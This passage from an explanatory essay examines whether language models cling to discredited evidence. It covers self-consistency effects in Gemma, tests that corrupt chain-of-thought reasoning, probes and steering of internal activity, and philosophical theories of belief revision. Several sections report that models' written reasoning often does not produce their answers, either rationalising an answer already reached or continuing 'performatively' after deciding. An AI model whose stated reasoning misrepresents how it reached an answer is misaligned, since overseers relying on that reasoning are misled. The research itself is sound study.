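Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on these posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. Across the three training runs on the original posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. Models often repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated number. When Tian and Rizoiu changed the number in the posts to 24 but kept the misleading wording, models trained on them still generated the claim that police had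 arrested people for arson.

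## Changing a model's earlier answer or its written reasoning

A language model's earlier answer can affect its later ones, even when nobody has given it false evidence. A researcher can measure this effect by deleting the first answer from the conversation and asking again.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then presented advice from another model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer matched Gemma's first answer, differed from it, or was blanked out. The researchers had invented the adviser and its answers. Gemma could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other half the researchers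 had replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it was shown its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it wasn't. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma never changed its answer when it was shown the first one and the adviser didn't disagree. Some of the changes with a hidden answer are noise, because the researchers sampled answers at random and an unsure model may pick differently the second time. But noise can't explain why showing Gemma its answer also raised the probability it gave that answer by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

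Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian observer to judge how much advice should have changed its confidence. Suppose Gemma gives its first answer a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if Gemma were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the odds should fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. That is a probability of 0.63, so Gemma should keep its answer.

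When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer on average. In the example, that reaction would lower its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch. It gave agreeing advice about the right weight, 1.1 times the ideal. Even an adviser that was right only half the time, no better than a coin flip, could change its answer. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

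The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal observer's, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.21 too high |
| Agrees | 0.05 too high | 0.09 too high |
| Disagrees | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too high |

This is how one model can both hold to an answer too firmly and give it up too easily. Seeing its earlier answer makes the model too confident in it, and being contradicted lowers that confidence too much. When both happen at once, the errors largely cancel, so a researcher who tested only that combination would find the model's confidence fairly reasonable, even though the model was still giving disagreement about twice the weight it should.

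The same two tendencies might contribute to the mixed results that Park and colleagues got when they withdrew evidence from models. But they did not test this, and withdrawing a premise is different from having an adviser name another answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They gave it an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right, so its second answer must have depended on the question too. They then tested whether models give more weight to anything written in the conversation than to what they learned in training. The effect of the visible answer was about as large when the conversation contained all the information Gemma needed, in a list of the latitudes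 of 400 fictitious cities, which counts against that explanation.

As a control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An ideal observer would give weight to another model's answer, which is some evidence about the city, but not to a reminder of its own answer, which adds no evidence.

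Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. The control shows that the answer's supposed source matters, but the reason could be simpler. Gemma was told it could change its original answer "if you want", which may make keeping that answer seem like the default. The larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. All of these models are now old, and all were choosing between fixed options.

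### Putting a mistake into the written reasoning

Gemma answered with a single letter, so there was no written reasoning to change. When a model writes a chain of thought, a researcher can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this corruption test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

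In one of their multiple-choice problems, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, deleted everything after that sentence and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose the nearest one, 4.67%. In this case, the answer depended on the written reasoning.

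Often the model's answer did not change when a mistake was added to its written reasoning. The next table covers four of the eight multiple-choice tasks that Lanham and colleagues gave to a model with 175 billion parameters. The last column shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake |
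|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

The model could already answer nearly all the easy science questions without writing out its reasoning, so it is not surprising that mistakes in the reasoning seldom changed its answers. On the logic questions, reasoning hardly improved the model's accuracy, but mistakes still changed almost a third of its answers, so reasoning can evidently determine an answer without making it more accurate.

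Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than a 175-billion-parameter one to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can more often answer confidently without the reasoning.

All these figures probably understate the effect of mistakes a little, because another model wrote the mistakes and up to about 20% of them were not plausible. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

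Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. With Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its written reasoning mattered more on the sets it found harder.

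The pattern might have been due to the type of alteration, which differed between the sets. Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the mathematics problems, but in the other sets they had inserted statements, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. To check this, they also tried false statements in the mathematics problems, which caused wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in hard arithmetic, which caused them 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of alteration.

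The figure for the hard reasoning tasks is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. That is still more than the 15% they found for exam questions and the 0% for school mathematics.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern at higher rates. A small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 followed inserted errors much less often, 2.7% to 16.8% of the time, and difficulty predicted its errors less well. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how their percentages apply to today's leading models.

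### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a mistake in the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, the model may have had the answer before it began to write. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and recorded each model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) just before it began its reasoning. They built a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from that activity.

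The probe's score is how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.98 for every model on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior. On sport it scored from 0.81 to 0.96. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning raised the models' accuracy most overall, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. The models seem to have worked out more of their answers to that task while writing their reasoning.

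A probe might detect activity that accompanies the answer without influencing it, so Cox and colleagues also altered the activity it had identified. Pushing this activity towards the opposite answer often changed the model's choice, and did so more often than random changes of the same size. The written reasoning sometimes changed to match the new answer. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw. After the push, it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning remained correct but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

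The experiment can't show that an early decision caused all of these effects, because the researchers kept steering the model throughout its response, including while it wrote its final answer. The early answers that the probe detects may also be closer to first impressions than to firm decisions. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

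Cox and colleagues had little success in changing the answers of a model trained specifically to reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success changing reasoning models' decisions about whether to use an outside tool. In some cases, a probe could predict these decisions before the models wrote anything. Altering the models' internal activity changed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the changed decision instead of resisting it.

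Models also tend to write reasons for what they would have answered anyway. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how confident Mistral 7B was in its answers to common-sense questions before it reasoned. The more confident it was, the more often its reasoning supported that answer, and the less it wrote about why the alternatives were wrong. This is only a correlation, and confident answers to easy questions may need less discussion.

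In other cases, the reasoning does produce the answer but continues after reaching it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely several reasoning models were to give each answer as they wrote. The models typically moved from passing guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the end. Nothing they wrote afterwards changed that answer's probability, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) calls such writing "performative" when the model continues without disclosing an answer it is already confident of.

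A mistake inserted after that point will probably change nothing, even if the earlier steps produced the answer. Jia and Mu found some sign of this: errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% three-quarters of the way through. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, likewise found that steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning had little effect or even did harm. On one set of logic problems, Gemma 2 9B was right 99% of the time, but corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer.

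### Where the answer appears in the text

Other corruption experiments have found the opposite, that the last steps matter most. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this can happen merely because the last steps contain the answer. Worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in a popular test set usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." A researcher who corrupts the last third of such a solution also corrupts that line, and the model may just copy the answer from it.

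Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B finished solutions and asked for the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points. Most of the apparent importance of the final steps therefore came from that line.

He then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately.

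| Share of correct answers | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, correct answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, correct answer line | 95% | 99% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 5% |

Both models did far better with bad reasoning and a correct last line than with good reasoning and a wrong last line. Correct reasoning still helped a good deal when the last line was wrong.

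In related tests, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line in at least 63% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in 1%. The problem may be small in the largest models, though the two biggest came from different families and Garcia gave each only 100 problems.

These results concern models reading finished solutions. When Garcia checked models while they were writing solutions, the models had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This fits the weaker probe results on logical deduction, since a model usually can't guess the result of several calculations in advance.

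The problem affects some corruption tests more than others. Lanham and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, deleted everything after the altered step and had the model write the rest, so there was usually no old answer line left to copy. But some of Jia and Mu's alterations stated a wrong answer outright, and a model that followed one might have been repeating the answer instead of reasoning from it. Such statements can't have been enough on their own to mislead the model, because they rarely did so in easy mathematics problems.

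### Repairing an error or explaining an answer afterwards

When a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its written reasoning, they often take this as a sign that the reasoning was never the real basis for the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common scoring rule of this kind, in which researchers replace the reasoning with three dots and count the original reasoning as faithful only if the answer changes.

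When the researcher inserts a mistake instead, the answer may also stay the same because the model notices the mistake and corrects it. If a problem mentions three apples and the altered step says seven, a model might write that the problem says three and carry on correctly. Its answer then depends on the written reasoning, including the correction. The answer would also be unchanged if the model had already settled on it and wrote the reasoning only as an explanation, because the answer would not depend on that reasoning.

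The most obvious way to tell them apart is to check whether the model mentions the mistake. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for mathematics problems, separating recoveries in which the model identified the error from those in which it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. They then varied the conditions to see whether both kinds of recovery changed in the same way.

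The recoveries in which a model identified the error responded differently from the silent ones, in which it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. GPT-4 identified errors most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, which exposed the discrepancy, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Its silent recoveries depended much less on this. Telling models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" increased the recoveries in which they identified the error and generally reduced the silent ones. Yee and colleagues concluded that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

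But a model may still be correcting an error when it recovers silently. In one experiment, the researchers made a written number too large by either 1 or 101. All three models recovered more often from the large error, and for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. If the written numbers had played no part in those answers, the size of the error should have made no difference, so the models must have been responding to it in some way without mentioning it.

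It can also be hard to decide whether a model has mentioned an error. Jia and Mu used another model to label the cases in which the right answer survived. Depending on how they worded its instructions, it classed between 4% and 89% of them as silent recoveries, meaning that the error was never mentioned. Two people labeled 500 cases by hand, including some where the error had carried through, and agreed 97% of the time. The wording that gave 89% matched their labels most closely, so most of the surviving answers were probably silent recoveries.

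Models may also treat inserted errors differently from their own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for mistakes that models had made themselves and then corrected without comment. It found none except where the model had probably seen the problem during training. Those exceptions fit the after-the-fact reading, since a model that has memorized the answer can give it even if its calculation is wrong.

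To judge whether written reasoning produced an answer, evidence from before the reasoning starts is more useful than how the model words its recovery from an inserted mistake. If a model gives the same answer when it is not allowed to reason, and a probe can detect that answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Most of the models' answers about anachronisms meet both conditions. If a model usually gets a problem wrong without reasoning and right with it, the reasoning probably did contribute, and a model that recovers from an inserted mistake is more likely to have corrected it.

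Another method leaves the reasoning as the model wrote it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step and had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, to see how each step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for errors, in wording too similar to show which check mattered. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

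In 24% of Qwen3 1.7B's responses, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward. In its longer "thinking" mode, the figure was 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began, but that doesn't follow. Someone good at long division will almost certainly reach the right answer, but she doesn't have it until she has done the division. A high chance of success at the start shows that the model can solve the problem, but not whether it needs to write out the steps.

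### Why a surviving answer is not yet perseverance

In the suicide-note experiments, participants' beliefs came partly from the scores that the debriefing later discredited. A model's written reasoning, however, may have had no effect on its answer. The model's baseline is the answer it would have given without the reasoning. If its actual answer was the same as the baseline, keeping that answer after the reasoning is discredited doesn't show belief perseverance.

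A model that keeps its answer because it corrected a mistake in its reasoning isn't showing perseverance either, since the corrected reasoning supports the answer.

The corruption test also differs more basically from a debriefing, in which a student remembers her score and learns that it was false. In a corruption test, the researcher removes the original step and runs the model on the edited text, so nothing remains of the reasoning that led to the first answer. It is as if the experimenter had gone back and given the student a different score. Her opinion of herself might turn out the same, but the original score could not be the cause, because she would never have received it. Withdrawing a premise mid-conversation is closer to a debriefing.

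A proper test of perseverance would start with questions that a model answers one way without reasoning and another way after reasoning. The researcher would leave the reasoning in view, show the model that a crucial step was false, and ask again. If the model kept the second answer more often than it gave that answer without the reasoning, the discredited step might still be having an effect. The researcher would also have to attribute the answer to another model and ask the same model to assess it, because Gemma kept its own visible answers even when it had been given no reasons for them.

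Suitable questions should not be hard to find. Du and colleagues found that only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers they studied were already likely at the first step when the models worked without thinking mode. With thinking mode, the figure for Qwen3 1.7B was 12.4%. In nearly all the other cases, something the model wrote while working on the question had led it to the wrong answer.

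## When keeping the belief is a mistake

A model may be right to keep an answer even if a discredited step still affects that answer. Whether it is right depends on how people and models ought to revise their beliefs, which experiments alone can't settle. The philosopher Gilbert Harman addressed this question in a 1984 article, "Positive versus Negative Undermining in Belief Revision", and in his book *Change in View* (1986). He used the debriefing experiments to argue that people may often keep beliefs whose original grounds they have lost.

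### Karen's aptitude report

In Harman's main example, a student called Karen receives a report on an aptitude test. According to the report, she has a lot of aptitude for science and music but little for history and philosophy. Her grades in physics (good) and philosophy (bad) fit the report, but she has also done well in history and badly in music. Karen decides that the report is right, and concludes that her history course must have been easy and that she can't have worked hard enough at music. Some days later, she learns that the report was about another student, and nobody can find her own results.

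Harman compared two theories of what Karen should do. The foundations theory says that every belief needs a justification, and that a person should give up a belief when it loses its last one. So Karen should stop believing that she has an aptitude for music. She should also stop believing that the history course was easy, because the report was her only reason for thinking so.

Under the coherence theory, she may keep a belief unless she has a special reason to doubt it. Her new beliefs still fit together without the report, because an easy course would explain how someone with little aptitude for history got a good grade.

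Most people would probably say that Karen should give up the new beliefs. Harman defended the coherence theory anyway, because people seldom remember why they came to believe something. He thought the participants in debriefing experiments kept their opinions because they had not kept track of their sources. If people had to abandon every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would have to abandon most of what they know. They could avoid this only by storing the reasons for every belief, which Harman thought would clutter their minds with information they don't need. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) disputes his principle that people should avoid such clutter.

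Harman thought that people should sometimes give up a belief because of what they learn about its origins. He accepted a principle of positive undermining, under which you should stop believing something if you positively believe that your reasons for it are no good. But he rejected negative undermining, under which you should stop whenever you can't connect the belief with an adequate justification.

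Under positive undermining, what Karen should do depends on what she remembers. If she hears about the mix-up after a few days, she presumably knows that the report persuaded her that the history course was easy, so she should give up that belief. But if she hears about it ten years later, when she remembers only that the course was easy, she has no reason to connect that belief with the report and may keep it.

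### Forgetting the evidence and learning that it was false

The participants in debriefing experiments had little time to forget anything. The firefighter students, for example, read the cases and learned in the same session that these were invented. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that such experiments are cases of positive undermining. If so, keeping the belief is irrational even on the coherence theory.

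A defender of Harman could reply that positive undermining applies only to people who believe their own reasons are no good. A debriefed student knows the case histories are worthless, but she may sincerely think her opinion depends on something else. On this reading, the people who understand their own beliefs least would be the most free to keep them.

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, suggests a stricter condition. He considers someone who forms a belief by the gambler's fallacy, such as that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and who remembers his reasoning and still thinks it was good. McGrath thinks he should give up the belief anyway, because he could find the mistake by applying ordinary human abilities to what he already knows. The condition doesn't apply when the mistake is harder to find. The logician Gottlob Frege could rationally believe one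 of his axioms until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it, since finding the contradiction took brilliance.

McGrath also imagines a woman who learned from a family friend as a child that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War. The woman has since forgotten who told her. When she later discovers that the friend is unreliable, she has no reason to give up the belief, because she remembers nothing that connects it with him.

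By this standard, the debriefed student is more like the gambler. She remembers the case histories, knows they were invented, and can probably remember that she had no firm opinion about firefighters an hour earlier. After ten years, Karen is like the person who has forgotten who told her about Nightingale.

Harman also assumes that people who have forgotten their original justification have no other. Richard Feldman (1989), in a review of *Change in View*, pointed out that they often acquire a new one. For example, he no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He thought he would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no such general reason to trust himself.

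The philosopher David Christensen made a similar point with two examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. In the first, you believe that India has more people than the United States, but you have forgotten where you learned it. In the second, you flip a coin and, without looking, decide to believe it landed tails. You can't cite the original grounds for either belief, but only the one about India is reasonable, because you have good reason to think it came from a reliable source. Hamid Vahid objects that neither example is a real case of forgotten evidence, because you never had any evidence about the coin and have forgotten only which reliable source told you about India.

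A general trust in your memory can justify keeping a belief when you don't know where it came from, but gives the belief much less support once you find out. If Feldman had just learned that his belief about Cuomo came from a hoax, he could not have defended it by pointing out that his beliefs about politicians were usually right.

Forgetting evidence differs from discovering that it was false. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their current evidence is poorer and no longer supports them. Someone who has forgotten a sound proof is still likely to be right about its conclusion, but someone who learns that a proof contained a fatal error can no longer rely on it as a reason to believe the conclusion.

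### Conservatism as a rule for belief

Epistemic or doxastic conservatism is the view that people should keep their beliefs unless they have a good reason to change them. It is a rule about how people ought to reason, unlike the conservatism that Ward Edwards measured with his bags of chips. In Harman's version, you may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to". A debriefing is normally such a reason, so his version seldom permits a debriefed student to keep the discredited belief.

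On a stronger version of conservatism, merely holding a belief gives it some justification. If so, a belief created by a false score in a debriefing experiment would, strangely, help to justify itself even after the experimenter had withdrawn the score. McGrath defends conservatism partly by limiting it, as the gambler's case suggests, so that it no longer supports keeping a belief when the person can easily work out that its grounds were bad.

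Some defenders of conservatism argue that changing one's mind takes time and effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that saving time and effort is a practical benefit and doesn't make the beliefs people keep any more likely to be true.

In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) uses the term "hardness arguments" for arguments that one method of revising beliefs must be rational because the alternative is too hard. Nobody can store every reason for every belief, but a debriefed student doesn't have to, because the experimenter has told her which evidence was false. The difficulty of tracking all her reasons doesn't excuse her from using that information.

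### Systems that store reasons

A computer can keep the records that Harman thought people could not. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes the truth maintenance system he published in 1979, which stores beliefs along with the reasons for them. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent and the conclusion that follows. When someone deletes a reason, the system keeps a conclusion only if a non-circular argument from basic beliefs still supports it.

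Suppose such a system stores Karen's beliefs. Her belief that she has an aptitude for science is supported by both the report and her physics grades, while her belief that she has an aptitude for music is supported only by the report. If the report is deleted, the system drops the belief about music but keeps the one about science. It also drops her beliefs that she has little aptitude for history and that the history course was easy. It would drop both even if Karen had entered each as a reason for the other, because their only remaining support would be each other.

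Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took a different approach in their 1985 theory, known as AGM. It represents what a person believes as a logically closed set of sentences, one that includes everything that follows from them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Revision adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction removes a belief without adding its opposite. In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992), Gärdenfors gives the example of discovering that a measuring instrument is faulty and having to give up beliefs based on its readings. Contraction therefore naturally corresponds to undermining, and revision to rebutting.

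AGM requires people to give up as little as possible, but there is often more than one way to do that. Someone who believes that it is cold and that it is raining, and has to give up the claim that both are true, could drop either belief. The theory therefore ranks beliefs by how "entrenched" they are and removes the less entrenched ones first.

Gärdenfors illustrated this with a man called Oscar. You believe that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, so you believe that he is wearing it. You then withdraw the belief that it is raining. Whether you should still believe that he is wearing his hat depends on which of these statements is more entrenched:

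- Either it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat.
- Either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat.

If a man wears a hat only when it rains, the statement "it is raining or he has no hat on" is more entrenched, and you should give up the belief that he has a hat on. If he wears one in all weather, the other statement is more entrenched, and you should keep the belief.

Gärdenfors concluded that a ranking can contain much of the information that Doyle's system stores as reasons. He also thought that keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom find that a justification has been withdrawn. Doyle replied that the ranking also has to change when someone draws new conclusions, and that if it contains all the information in the reasons, updating it should take about as much effort as updating the reasons.

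The theory can therefore give the right answer about Karen only if somebody has ranked her beliefs to reflect her reasons. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue more generally that any account of belief revision must consider the arguments behind beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) similarly argues that the coherence reading of AGM has problems because it neglects whether a belief is derived from other beliefs.

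Doyle also showed how his system could imitate Harman's conservatism. A programmer could give every belief an extra reason, which holds unless someone has directly challenged the belief. Karen's belief in her musical aptitude could then survive the loss of the report, since nobody has said that she is unmusical. The system would show belief perseverance by design, unless the programmer also counted an attack on the grounds for a belief as a challenge to the belief itself.

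In both the simplified system and AGM, a belief is either present or absent. But Karen has lost one of her two reasons for believing in her aptitude for science, so she should keep the belief with less confidence. She needs probabilities to work out how much less.

### What false evidence can properly leave behind

Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. You then read a report that you would be four times as likely to see if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Later, you learn that the writer made up the report and would have written the same thing either way. The report should now multiply the odds by 1 instead of 4, which returns the probability to 0.5.

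Anderson and colleagues accepted that a belief need not always return to its starting point. False data might make someone notice a real mechanism that could have produced such data, or recall real evidence they had underweighted. Suppose the invented report reminded you of a genuine fact that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Nobody has discredited this fact, so even odds should rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6.

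Your confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and then fell only to 0.6, so an experimenter who compared you with people who had never seen the report would find that a third of its effect had survived. The experimenter might call this belief perseverance, but you would have made no mistake. If you had stopped at 0.7, half of the remaining 0.2 would be justified.

Anderson and colleagues answered their own caveat by pointing out that, in their experiments, opposite sets of false data led students to opposite lasting beliefs. The true relationship could not be both more positive and more negative than the students had first thought.

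This shows that some of the students were wrong, but not that they had reasoned badly. Suppose someone else starts at 0.5 and reads an invented report against your claim, and her probability falls to 0.2. Before she learns that the report was false, she recalls a genuine fact that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false. Once she discards the report, her probability should be 0.4, while yours should be 0.6. One of you has moved away from the truth, but you have both correctly weighed the facts you remember. If you told each other those facts, they would cancel and you would both return to 0.5.

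The opposite beliefs are more troubling because the false cases may have affected which facts the students remembered. The students were assigned cases at random, so both groups should have had similar knowledge of real firefighters, and a fair search of that knowledge should have led them to about the same belief. If the false cases made them search for different things, those cases still caused the gap between the groups, even if everything the students recalled was true.

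### How much to discount a one-sided search

Suppose you know of five real firefighters, and the claim is that bold people do the job better. Each firefighter independently has a 60% chance of fitting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If you pick one at random and that firefighter fits the claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This is the genuine fact in the earlier example, and it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6.

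But suppose the invented report makes you look for a bold and successful firefighter, and you go through the five until you find one, ignoring the others. You would find at least one 99% of the time if the claim were true (1 − 0.4⁵) and 92% of the time if it were false (1 − 0.6⁵). Finding one therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.92, or about 1.07, so your probability should be about 0.52, not 0.6.

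The firefighter you remember is real, but he is poor evidence because you would probably have found someone like him even if the claim were false. You can correct for this without forgetting him by considering all five. If three fit the claim and two don't, two of the three cancel the two that don't, and the remaining one multiplies the odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, you would then have a sound reason for a probability of 0.6.

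*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes arguments that reject a belief as unjustified because a defective process, such as wishful thinking, produced it. A belief based on a one-sided search usually calls for a milder response than rejection, because the facts the search turned up may be true and relevant. Those facts deserve less weight until the person has looked equally hard for facts on the other side.

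People should discount explanations even more than remembered cases. The firefighter students could explain whichever relationship they had read about, and the mechanisms they described for both may be real. Thinking of only one mechanism is very little evidence of which matters more. Debriefed students in the first experiment also knew that others had seen evidence for the opposite relationship, so they had good reason to ask what explanations they would have thought of after reading the other booklet.

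Anderson and colleagues also thought it reasonable to be suspicious of challenges to a theory that already has good support from several sources. Someone who has worked with firefighters for twenty years has little reason to revise their view when one case turns out to be invented. Students whose belief came from two cases they had read an hour earlier had more reason to revise it.

### Four questions about a belief that survives

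These arguments suggest four questions to ask when a person or a model keeps a belief after losing part of its support:

1. Did the discredited item support the belief in the first place?
2. Does any independent support remain?
3. Did the person or model gather that support fairly?
4. Does the remaining confidence match the remaining support?

If the discredited evidence never supported the belief, there is nothing to revise. If it was the only support, the person should return to what she would have believed without it, which may mean having no opinion. She shouldn't conclude that the belief is false just because it lost its support.

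A baseline group shows whether false evidence affected people's beliefs on average, but not whether it affected a particular person. A researcher can check a single language model by asking it the same question many times in new conversations that leave out the false evidence. To test whether the model looks for reasons fairly, the researcher could give one copy false evidence for a claim and another copy false evidence against it, retract the evidence, and ask each copy for its remaining reasons. If the copies give different reasons, the retracted evidence is probably still affecting which reasons they find.

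The table applies the questions to three of Karen's possible reactions and to an example about the capital of Australia.

| What happens | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A justified answer survives | Karen still thinks she is good at science because of her physics grades, but is less sure | Correct |
| An unjustified answer survives | Karen still thinks she is good at music, with only the report to support it | Belief perseverance |
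| A justified answer disappears | Karen decides that she is bad at science because the report was not hers | A mistake, because losing one reason is not evidence of the opposite |
| A correct answer has false stated grounds | Someone says that Canberra is the capital because it is Australia's largest city | Keep the answer and withdraw the reason |

A researcher who looked only for belief perseverance would miss it when Karen wrongly gives up her belief about science. Many of the models Park and colleagues tested made this kind of error, dropping a candidate who still had the highest score.

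The person who names Canberra probably learned that it was the capital long before anyone asked her why. Sydney is much larger, so her reason is false, but her answer never depended on it. But anyone who wants to keep a belief can use the excuse that she has other reasons for it. Many of the debriefed firefighter students seem to have thought they had such reasons. Their groups' answers still depended on which cases they had read, so the false evidence must have mattered to at least some of them. With a model, the researcher can check whether it still answers "Canberra" when nobody asks for reasons and the conversation has not mentioned the city's size.

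Confidence matters even when the answer is right. Suppose you start at 0.5, the report multiplies the odds by 4, and a fact you gathered fairly multiplies them by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 6, which gives a probability of about 0.86. After someone discredits the report, you should still think the claim more likely true than false, but at 0.6. If you stay at 0.86, you have the right answer with far too much confidence. A test that only asks a model to choose between A, B and C can't detect this error.

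### Objecting to an answer and showing that its grounds are false

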